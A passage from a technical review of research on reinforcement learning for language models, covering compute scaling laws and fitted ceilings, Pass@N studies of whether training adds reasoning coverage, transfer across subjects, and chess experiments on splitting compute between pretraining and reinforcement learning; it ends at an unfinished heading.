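Khatri and colleagues combined the best-performing choices from their experiments into a recipe they call ScaleRL and used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the log-sigmoid law to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 hours, and got a ceiling of 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours gave the same ceiling, and fitting the whole run gave 65.5%.

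A power law, the curve researchers usually use to describe pretraining, did much worse on the same data. When the team fitted one to the first half of the run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, the prediction fell to 74%. The power law predicted the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, when the plateau was already visible.

However, the successful forecast was easier than it sounds. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and would have made 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add no more than about 3 points, and a forecast of no further change would have been nearly right. The same is true of the team's other large run, on Llama 4 Scout, a bigger Meta model that activates about 17 billion parameters per token. The team fitted that curve to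 the first 16,000 hours, by which point the model had made about 90% of its gain. The experiments therefore support forecasts of the last tenth of a run's progress much better than forecasts made before the midpoint, which developers would want most.

Khatri and colleagues also defend their choice of curve partly by how well it fitted this run, so the run isn't a fully independent test of it. Better evidence is that the fitted ceiling stayed within 1.5 points across three separate ScaleRL runs. The team uses a 2-point margin of error when it compares ceilings.

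### Different ceilings for different methods

Different methods reached different final scores as compute increased. The team compared ScaleRL with its own versions of four published recipes, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 61% in the standard setup. The recipe the team labels DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek because the team kept ε at 0.2, while DeepSeek used 10 for R1.

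Small technical choices moved the ceiling by surprising amounts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has separate limits on how much a token's probability can rise and fall. According to a practitioner's blog post about the research, also titled *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the fitted ceiling fell from 53% to 48% when the team raised DAPO's upper limit from 0.26 to 0.27.

Numerical precision mattered even more. In large training runs, one set of GPUs writes the answers and another updates the weights, using different software. Small rounding differences can make the two sets compute different probabilities for the same token, and this error directly affects GRPO's probability ratio, ρ. When the team made both sides calculate the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, the fitted ceiling of its baseline method rose from 52% to 61%. For comparison, switching from the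 8-billion-parameter model to Scout raised ScaleRL's ceiling by 10 points.

The gains from these improvements were not additive. After assembling ScaleRL, the team removed its components one at a time and trained each reduced version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions ended up within the 2-point margin of one another and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. The precision fix, which had added 9 points to the baseline, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, probably because several of the components correct the same instability and any one of them is enough. The fix still helped on Scout.

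Settings that slowed the model down at first sometimes raised its ceiling. The table gives the fitted values for several ScaleRL runs.

| Run | Ceiling *A* | Midpoint *C*mid (GPU-hours) | Steepness *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard setup | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Same, with 2,048 answers per step instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Same, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
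| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |
| 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code: mathematics score | 59.5% | 2,896 | 2.05 |
| Same run: code score | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 |

After about 2,500 GPU-hours, the standard run had made half of its eventual gain and the run with larger batches only about 8%. Judged at that point, the smaller batches looked better, but the run with larger batches eventually scored 3.5 points higher. That gap is only a little wider than the margin of error, but the small-batch runs also stopped improving early on outside tests.

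A plateau in one run therefore shows only that this model has nearly finished learning with this recipe and these problems, and reinforcement learning in general may still produce gains. Similarly, a developer whose scores rise after a change of recipe may have raised the level at which scores plateau without using more compute.

### Both laws beyond the fitted range

Cheng and colleagues tested the two laws by fitting them to scores from the first 200 steps of a run and then continuing to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They did this twice with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, training it with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems in one run and on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems in the other. They measured scores on five public benchmarks, three in mathematics, one in programming and one in planning, whereas Khatri and colleagues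 fitted their curves to scores on held-out problems from the training set.

Up to step 200, the laws fit the data almost equally well. Across the ten combinations of run and benchmark, the shares of variation they explained never differed by more than 0.04, and the log-linear law did slightly better on three of the ten despite having one fewer adjustable parameter.

The two runs diverged after step 200. The run with mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run that included programming began to saturate, and the log-linear law overpredicted its scores by a growing margin, while the log-sigmoid law tracked them better on most benchmarks and on their average. On AIME 2024, the early log-linear fits gave the mixed run 22 points per tenfold increase in compute and the mathematics run 13, so a developer who had only the first 200 steps would probably have expected the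 mathematics run to flatten instead.

Neither law extrapolated reliably to the programming and planning benchmarks, where scores fluctuated more than in mathematics. Each set of training problems had only one long run, so some of the divergence between the runs may be due to chance.

The fitted ceilings are even less reliable than the predicted scores. The mathematics run's fit for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, put the ceiling at 100% and the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, although the fitted part of the run was only around 4,000 hours long. For the mixed run, the same model and scores gave a ceiling on that test of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with it measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as long-run limits.

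They also offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit. In their account, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of choosing strategies that work. In a simplified version with a single training problem, both laws approximate the rise in the score over a limited range, usually to within a few points. Which law has the smaller error depends on the range, so the mathematics gives no general reason to prefer the straight line or the S-shaped curve. Only longer runs can settle which one a given model is following.

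### Model size, data and compute

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model as well as the amount of training. They applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, training 63 models in all on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the error *L*, which is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model fails to solve, and fitted

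$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *E* sets the starting level of the error and *k* measures how efficiently the model learns. Tan and colleagues call the relationship log-linear, but each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed percentage of the remaining errors, whereas under the log-linear law above it adds a fixed number of points.

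In one fit for the base models, *K*max was 0.135 and *N*₀ was 13.1 billion. With those values, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 10% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% at 32 billion and 23% at 72 billion. The limit for an arbitrarily large model is 27%. To halve its errors, the 72-billion-parameter model would need about 430 times as much compute, and even an arbitrarily large model would need about 170 times as much. Larger models learn more efficiently, but the advantage of size shrinks beyond 32 billion parameters. At a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one because each of its training steps used less compute, so it could take more of them.

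Fits to the models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the learning curve of the 72-billion-parameter model. The same form of law fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, though *K*max was only 0.089 in the comparable fit. Model families seem to share the shape of the curve but differ in the size of their gains.

Under this law the error keeps falling towards zero, which seems to contradict the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found. But Tan and colleagues noticed that their curves were S-shaped, and in an appendix they describe an alternative, essentially the log-sigmoid law, with a minimum error that depends on the size of the model. After fitting it to the first 30% of each run, they could predict the rest. In those fits, the most that reinforcement learning could reduce the error rose from 7 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 at 7 billion and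 33 at 32 billion, then slipped to 31 at 72 billion. Larger models would therefore gain more from reinforcement learning, but only up to a certain size. These figures are tentative, since Tan and colleagues say that several parts of the alternative law remain poorly determined.

They also tested whether the supply of problems limits the gains. Holding the total amount of training fixed, they used fewer distinct problems and repeated each one more often. Repeating the problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repetitions the models began to overfit. Repetition is less wasteful here than in pretraining because the model writes new answers each time. Even so, ScaleRL drops any problem that the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

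More training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, from school problems to AIME. Scores on a programming test and a science test barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse on logic puzzles. A scaling law fitted to one subject therefore predicts results in another poorly, which agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found on programming and planning.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

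In some respects these experiments go further than the published frontier runs. The 8-billion-parameter model received about as many GPU-hours, on newer chips, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which activates more than four times as many parameters per token. It generated about 15 million answers (2,048 per step over 7,400 steps), compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. The small model therefore had far more opportunity to reach a plateau, so its saturation is weak evidence about whether R1-Zero was near one.

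Developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. In the invented run, a tenfold increase adds 16 points if the model starts from the midpoint but only 3 if it starts from 100,000 hours. How much these increases in compute helped therefore depends on where each model was on its curve, and no developer has published that for a frontier model.

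The log-sigmoid law also assumes a fixed model and training data, but frontier developers change both between releases. A new base model, a longer answer limit or a new set of problems can each raise the ceiling on scores, so scores could keep rising steadily from release to release even if every training run flattened out.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they trained mostly on mathematics problems with a single final answer. The blog post about ScaleRL describes the reliance on one dataset and mostly one model as the research's main weakness. The run on mathematics and code is a partial exception, since the log-sigmoid law fitted both scores, although the code score rose more gradually. Frontier developers now also train on long tasks with tools, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future research. Tan and colleagues expect tools and long-term memory to make reinforcement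 learning considerably more efficient, but neither team tested this.

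## Sampling tests of what reinforcement learning changes

The scaling experiments measured how a model's average score rises with training, but they do not show what the model has learned. It may have learned to solve problems that the base model could not, or it may be producing more often the solutions that the base model already found occasionally. The second possibility would limit the gains from reinforcement learning, because further training would not help once the model produced those solutions reliably.

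### What Pass@N can show

Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Pass@N is the average of this chance over the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. After training, the model always solves the first and never the second. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 50%, but Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the base model would almost certainly solve each problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. The two models have equal scores at about 35 attempts per problem.

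A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once in a large number of attempts. Coverage depends on the number of attempts, so a problem counted as unsolved may be one the model solves very rarely.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would find the right answer at least once for 64% of the problems.

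### The case that training only reweights

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

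The team also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
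| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the training problems. A likely reason is that when the model rarely solved a problem, all eight of its answers were usually wrong, and a group with no correct answers provides no learning signal in GRPO. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems kept changing the same weights and could make correct answers to the hard problems even rarer.

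The losses are small, though, and don't always occur. After 150 steps, coverage of the other problems had dropped by less than a percentage point, and on the easier MATH500 test it had risen from 96.2% to 97.2%. One of the six algorithms the team compared, Reinforce++, left coverage slightly above the base model's on all three sets of problems. The data better support the claim that this kind of training adds little coverage than the claim that it always removes some.

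Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model also solved 19 of those. The team also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but checked this on only two problems.

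By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. So a model of this size could become more capable than reinforcement learning made it.

If the base model's coverage is a ceiling, the model in the table could in principle raise its Pass@1 on problems outside the training set to about 69%. After about 29 passes through the training problems, it had reached only 28% and was improving more slowly, while its score on the training problems kept climbing. All six algorithms fell more than 40 points short of the base model's coverage. The slowdown in these runs therefore came from the training itself, long before the base model's limits could have stopped it.

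### Longer training and sounder reasoning

ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL attributed the earlier findings to researchers training on a single subject and stopping before real exploration could begin.

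Later papers give different accounts of ProRL's results. Wen and colleagues report that it found new reasoning patterns but also a loss of coverage. Cheng and colleagues report that it found broader coverage, with large gains mostly on tests where the base model had solved little. Both can be right if coverage rose on some tests and fell on others. If ProRL is right about exploration, an early plateau may only mean that training is unfinished, and a developer who stops there would underestimate the method.

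Wen and colleagues instead object to the measure, pass@N. It counts a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, and a base model with 1,024 attempts has many chances to be right by accident. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, checking each answer several times, and the team verified some of the hardest cases by hand.

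The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained with DAPO under ordinary Pass@N, as in the earlier study. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was published after the base model's training data ended. The gap was much less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found proper solutions, and there was no gain on Minerva. The training problems all had whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers.

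GRPO can improve a model's reasoning without checking it. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Attempts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of +1.46, and attempts with flawed reasoning get −0.36. A right answer reached through flawed reasoning still gets +1.69, but this is rare enough that the update favours correct reasoning overall. The argument fails if the model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers, a possibility that Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

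Their experiment used only one pair of models and a judge that can make mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects sound reasoning, this lowers the base model's results more, because it has fewer successes on each problem. Yue and colleagues had also read the reasoning themselves for the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024.

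Lucky guesses cannot explain the programming results either, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a guess. But the programming evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite another model, AceReason-Nemotron, that kept its lead over its base model on LiveCodeBench.

Their training run also shows how a plateau can arise while the model still has much to learn. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers rested on flawed reasoning. GRPO doesn't update the model when every sampled answer to a problem is correct, so it leaves those flaws in place. Harder problems or a check on the reasoning might help, but more compute on the same problems wouldn't.

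### Coverage that rises and falls

Cheng and colleagues found that coverage both rose and fell within a single training run. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems as Qwen3-14B-Base and sampled 1,024 answers to every test question. BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
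|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was a higher Pass@1 with lower coverage. BoxNet, where the base models seldom succeeded, showed the reverse. In the Gemma row, oddly, the model became less accurate on average but solved more puzzles. It lost 2,819 correct answers on the 16 puzzles it could already solve and gained 1,011 on 14 new ones. On one of the new puzzles, it went from 0 to 749 correct answers in 1,024 samples after being trained only on mathematics.

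The AIME figures deserve little weight. Each set has 30 questions, and each change in coverage came from two of them. Three of those four questions changed status because of one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. The programming data contain a clearer loss. Before training, Qwen solved a problem about sums of differences in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code together, it never solved the problem because all its programs ran out of time.

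### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To see what had changed, the team sorted answers by reasoning route, the basic method an answer uses, such as algebra or a search through all cases. The team collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from mathematics, science and programming tests from Qwen before and after the mathematics training. A language model that was not told which version had written each answer described the methods and grouped the answers whose methods matched.

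After training, the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, and the trained model always used the fastest of them. But 487 of the 3,840 answers after training (12.7%) took a route that none of the 16 base answers to the same question took. In one case, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search.

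The 12.7% figure is not enough to show that training created new methods. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 answers, so a second batch of base answers would also contain some routes missing from the first. Chess allows a cleaner test because each position has a short list of legal moves. The next section describes an experiment that tracks how training changes a model's choices among those moves.

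Cheng and colleagues explain these shifts with the same two-stage account that they use for the scaling laws. In symbols, the model chooses a strategy *z* for problem *x* and then writes an answer *y* using it:

$$P(z, y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

The shift towards strategies that work on the training problems carries over to new problems in proportion to their similarity. In the limit of a very small drift penalty, the trained model uses only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, which we can call the favoured ones. Among these it keeps the base model's proportions. The chance that it picks a strategy that works on the new problem is therefore

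$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{works}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{works and is favoured})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{is favoured})}$$

A hypothetical base model tries algebra on 60% of its attempts at a puzzle, exhaustive search on 39.9% and step-by-step simulation on 0.1%. Only simulation solves the puzzle, and it always does. If training removes algebra and keeps the ratio of search to simulation the same, the chance of choosing simulation rises to 0.1/40, or 0.25%, and Pass@1024 rises from 64% to 92%. If training instead removes simulation, Pass@1024 falls to zero.

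Coverage can therefore grow without any new strategy, and it can shrink while the average score rises. The mathematical model shows that reweighting is enough to explain the coverage results. But because it assumes a fixed list of strategies, it can't show whether real training also creates new ones. Its conditions, such as training problems with no overlap in the features that the model uses, are also much simpler than those of real training.

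On this account, a model plateaus once the favoured strategies have taken over, and its final score depends on whether those strategies suit the test. More training on the same problems can't bring back a suppressed strategy, though training on different problems might. When the team added programming problems to the training set, Qwen's Pass@1024 on BoxNet rose to 67.0% instead of 51.0%, while its coverage on CodeContests, a programming test, fell from 63.7% to 60.5%.

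### Transfer to other subjects

If training changes general habits of reasoning, it should also affect performance on subjects it never covered. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger Qwen model and the other by GRPO.

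Both versions improved greatly in mathematics, rising from 13.0% on AIME 2024 to 52.0% and 55.7%. Outside mathematics, fine-tuning lowered the score on LiveCodeBench from 29.7% to 21.9% and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.2% to 42.3%. GRPO raised the same scores to 40.6% and 70.0%. It also changed the model's word choice much less than fine-tuning did, which fits the view that reinforcement learning adjusts habits the model already has, while fine-tuning imposes habits from elsewhere.

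The team's summary measure, the Transferability Index, is less reliable than the individual test scores. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. One fine-tuned model scored 741.5 on the index despite getting worse on two of the four tests, because its gain in mathematics was small and its score on one of the other tests, ACPBench, started at only 10.7%.

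Cheng and colleagues used the same mathematics problems and Qwen model, and added Gemma. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen, 2025 experiment | Qwen, 2026 experiment | Gemma, 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
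| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| ToolUse (writing tool calls) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

When trained on the same data, Qwen improved on planning and science while Gemma declined, and the reverse happened on tool calls. The model family may not be the cause, because Gemma had already been post-trained and Qwen had not. The two Qwen columns also show conflicting results on instructions and false answers. The 2025 experiment trained Qwen further, to 55.7% on AIME 2024 against 33.1% in the other experiment, and set up the tests somewhat differently. The set-up can matter a lot, since the untrained Qwen scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one experiment and 54.3% in the other.

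In both experiments, fine-tuning on another model's answers harmed performance outside mathematics more than reinforcement learning did. After fine-tuning in the later experiment, Gemma did worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen did worse on 10 of them. Reinforcement learning also causes some forgetting.

The fall in Qwen's tool-use score bears on any claim that reinforcement learning, tool use and external memory strengthen one another. In one example, the trained model wrote the correct tool call but failed because it kept going, inventing further interaction and repeating the call. Training that improves reasoning on self-contained problems can make a model worse at stopping to let an outside program answer. So a flat average across many subjects may hide gains in some and losses in others, and a plateau in mathematics is weak evidence of a plateau elsewhere.

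### Predicting the result from the base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute can't be settled in general because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do before training. Qu measures this by how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and by whether it can carry out each separate step when told which one to do.

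If a model can already do the steps of a task and combine them, reinforcement learning makes its existing solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, the problem is composition. If it lacks some of the steps, it must first learn them from other training. These differences would explain why researchers who study different models and tasks reach opposite conclusions.

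To test the idea, Qu used puzzles on five-digit strings with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each puzzle required two to four operations, with each kind used at least once. Qu fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the operations, with or without examples of combinations, and then trained them for 150 rounds with GRPO.

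The Qwen3 model that had practised the operations only separately performed each one perfectly but solved none of 150 test puzzles in 64 attempts each, before or after reinforcement learning. When Qu first gave it 100 examples of combinations, reinforcement learning raised its Pass@1 from 6.4% to 45.2% and its Pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%. With 300 examples, Pass@1 rose from 75.1% to 98.8% and Pass@64 from 89.3% to 100%, so most of the improvement was now in reliability.

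Gemma was the exception. Without any examples of combinations, it also solved no test puzzles before reinforcement learning, but its Pass@1 averaged 47.6% afterward. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training puzzles at least once within 64 attempts each. These rare successes, which a test on 150 puzzles had not detected, gave GRPO something to reinforce.

The results support the first measurement much better than the second. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that checking each step separately improves the prediction. Some models that failed the second operation when asked for it alone still used it correctly in complete solutions. The models were also tiny, the puzzles were artificial, and real problems seldom divide so neatly into steps.

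When a training run stays flat at zero from the start, like Verma's first one, the score may look like the model's limit even if a few worked examples would raise it. Before spending more compute on such a run, a developer can sample the model many times on the training problems to see whether it ever succeeds.

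## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

In Qu's string puzzles, whether reinforcement learning worked depended on what the model could already do. Large models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, so a developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The scaling experiments described earlier can't show how to divide it, because they started from models that were already pretrained. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues trained chess models from scratch and varied both stages.

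### Chess as a test bed

Pretraining a large language model dozens of times would cost too much, and its training text is so varied that researchers struggle to trace an ability to its source. Chess avoids both problems. Small models can learn to play passably, so researchers can afford many runs. Human games are plentiful, and a chess engine can judge every legal move. The team wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, its old square, its new square and a marker for special cases such as check), so the models needed a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.

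In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess in 2022. The longest runs covered about 52 billion tokens. The team removed any game that contained a position from the puzzles used in later training or from the tests.

Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason before moving. They don't use words, so their reasoning consists of several possible continuations of the game, followed by the one they choose. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated the continuations for the training examples, and a chess engine picked the best. Finally, GRPO trained the models on 62,300 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

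The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. It applied reinforcement learning to four of those sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million), starting from versions with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations of size and pretraining. The main scores come from 1,160 test puzzles at four levels of difficulty. Most of the models could not solve puzzles at a fifth, harder level.

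Shen and colleagues measured compute in arithmetic operations. They estimated that each token takes 6 operations per parameter in pretraining and 10 in reinforcement learning: 2 to generate it, 2 to run it through the reference copy of the model for GRPO's drift penalty, and 6 to update the weights.

### How pretraining shapes the reinforcement learning curve

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in games it hasn't seen, predicted Pass@1 after reinforcement learning very well. The rank correlation between the two would have a magnitude of 1 if ranking the models by loss and by score gave the same order. The magnitude rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations.

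Pretraining also affected how fast the models improved. The team fitted the log-linear law to each run and found that the slope grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. It combined the two findings in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C*ref a reference amount of RL compute. The function *f* gives the score at *C*ref, and *g* is the slope. In refits that each left out one model size, increasing pretraining tokens tenfold raised *g* by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and increasing parameters tenfold raised it by 0.4 to 1.4.

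The formula predicted runs left out of the fit with a typical error of about 2 points. When the team left out every run of the largest model and predicted them from the smaller ones, the error rose to 4.8 points. A developer planning a bigger model would also have to predict its results from smaller ones.

### A steeper slope as compounding

If more pretraining makes the slope steeper, the same increase in RL compute adds more points to a well-pretrained model than to a poorly pretrained one.

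For example, suppose a model starts at a score of 10% and gains 4 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. With ten times as many pretraining tokens, it starts at 16% and gains 5.7 points for each tenfold increase, or 1.7 points more. The two starting scores and the 4-point gain are invented, but the 1.7-point difference is within the team's estimates.

| | Initial RL compute | 100 times as much |
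|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 10% | 18% |
| Ten times the pretraining tokens | 16% | 27.4% |

More pretraining alone adds 6 points and more reinforcement learning alone adds 8, so the expected score is 24% if the two gains simply add together. The actual score is 3.4 points higher because the model with more pretraining gains an extra 1.7 points from each of the two tenfold increases in RL compute. Each further tenfold increase would widen the gap by another 1.7 points for as long as the log-linear law held.

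On the log-odds scale, however, the compounding disappears. Multiplying the odds by the two separate factors predicts 27.3%, almost exactly the score in the table. The team's fitted curves for puzzles of middling difficulty show some compounding on both scales. At a pretraining loss of 0.55, the curves put the score at 6.3% before reinforcement learning and 14.2% after 10²⁰ operations of it. At a loss of 0.50, the figures are 10.4% and 24.2%. That last score is 6 points higher than adding the separate gains predicts, but only about 2 points higher than multiplying the odds predicts, which is no more than the formula's typical error. The chess results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning adds more points after more pretraining, but weak evidence that the two do more than multiply the odds by fixed factors.

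One reason better pretraining could speed up reinforcement learning is that a stronger model earns rewards more often. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which a reward requires every decision in a sequence to be correct. With six decisions, an AI model that gets each one right 60% of the time earns a reward in about 5% of attempts, and one that gets each right 80% of the time earns a reward in about 26%. The chess puzzles also reward only complete solutions.

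Pretraining may also affect the height of the plateau. Only the runs with 20 million parameters were long enough to estimate it. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

### The best split of a fixed budget

The team compared runs that used the same total compute to find the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. With a small budget, stopping pretraining early leaves the model too weak to benefit from the extra reinforcement learning. As the budget grows, further pretraining adds less and less, so reinforcement learning becomes the better use of additional compute.

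The fitted formula gives a similar trend, with the best share rising from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. But the formula's form partly builds in this result, because *f* has a maximum while the log-linear term can grow forever, so the measured runs are better evidence. The exact share also matters little, since the predicted score changes slowly near the best split.

Patel and colleagues reach a different conclusion about large budgets. In their model, which is far simpler than a language model, the best share for reinforcement learning can rise over one range of budgets and fall over another. It also depends on how noisy the fine-tuning examples are.

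Pretraining and reinforcement learning may not need to be separate stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares staged training with a method that mixes pretraining-style data into the reinforcement learning updates. At equal compute, the mixed method had the best accuracy and coverage on the generalisation tests at almost every budget.

In the chess experiments, additional pretraining often raised the larger models' coverage, measured by Pass@16, more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. Their Pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, but the smallest model's rose sharply early on.

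### Easy and hard puzzles

The team also used chess to examine more closely whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. They estimated the model's probability of playing each legal move in a position, averaging over 128 samples of its reasoning, and tracked how these probabilities changed during training.

On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three before reinforcement learning, and training increased its probability. On hard puzzles, it was more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three, or for the correct move to stay outside the top three while the most likely wrong move gained probability. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. The correct move became the most likely during reinforcement learning, but another wrong move also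 kept a large share of the probability.

This mixture helps explain why Pass@1 rose while Pass@16 barely moved. It also fits poorly with the idea that training only exaggerates the model's existing preferences by the same amount everywhere. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best uniform sharpening of the fine-tuned model's probabilities accounted for only 17% of the change after 750 steps.

The rise of rare moves does not prove that the models gained a new ability, because a move with a 4% probability would turn up at least once in 48% of sets of 16 attempts. The same caveat applies to the new reasoning routes that Cheng and colleagues counted. The training set may also have limited progress on hard puzzles, since 70% of its puzzles came from the two easiest levels. The models' reasoning became broader, with more candidate moves, but hardly any deeper.

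### From chess to language models

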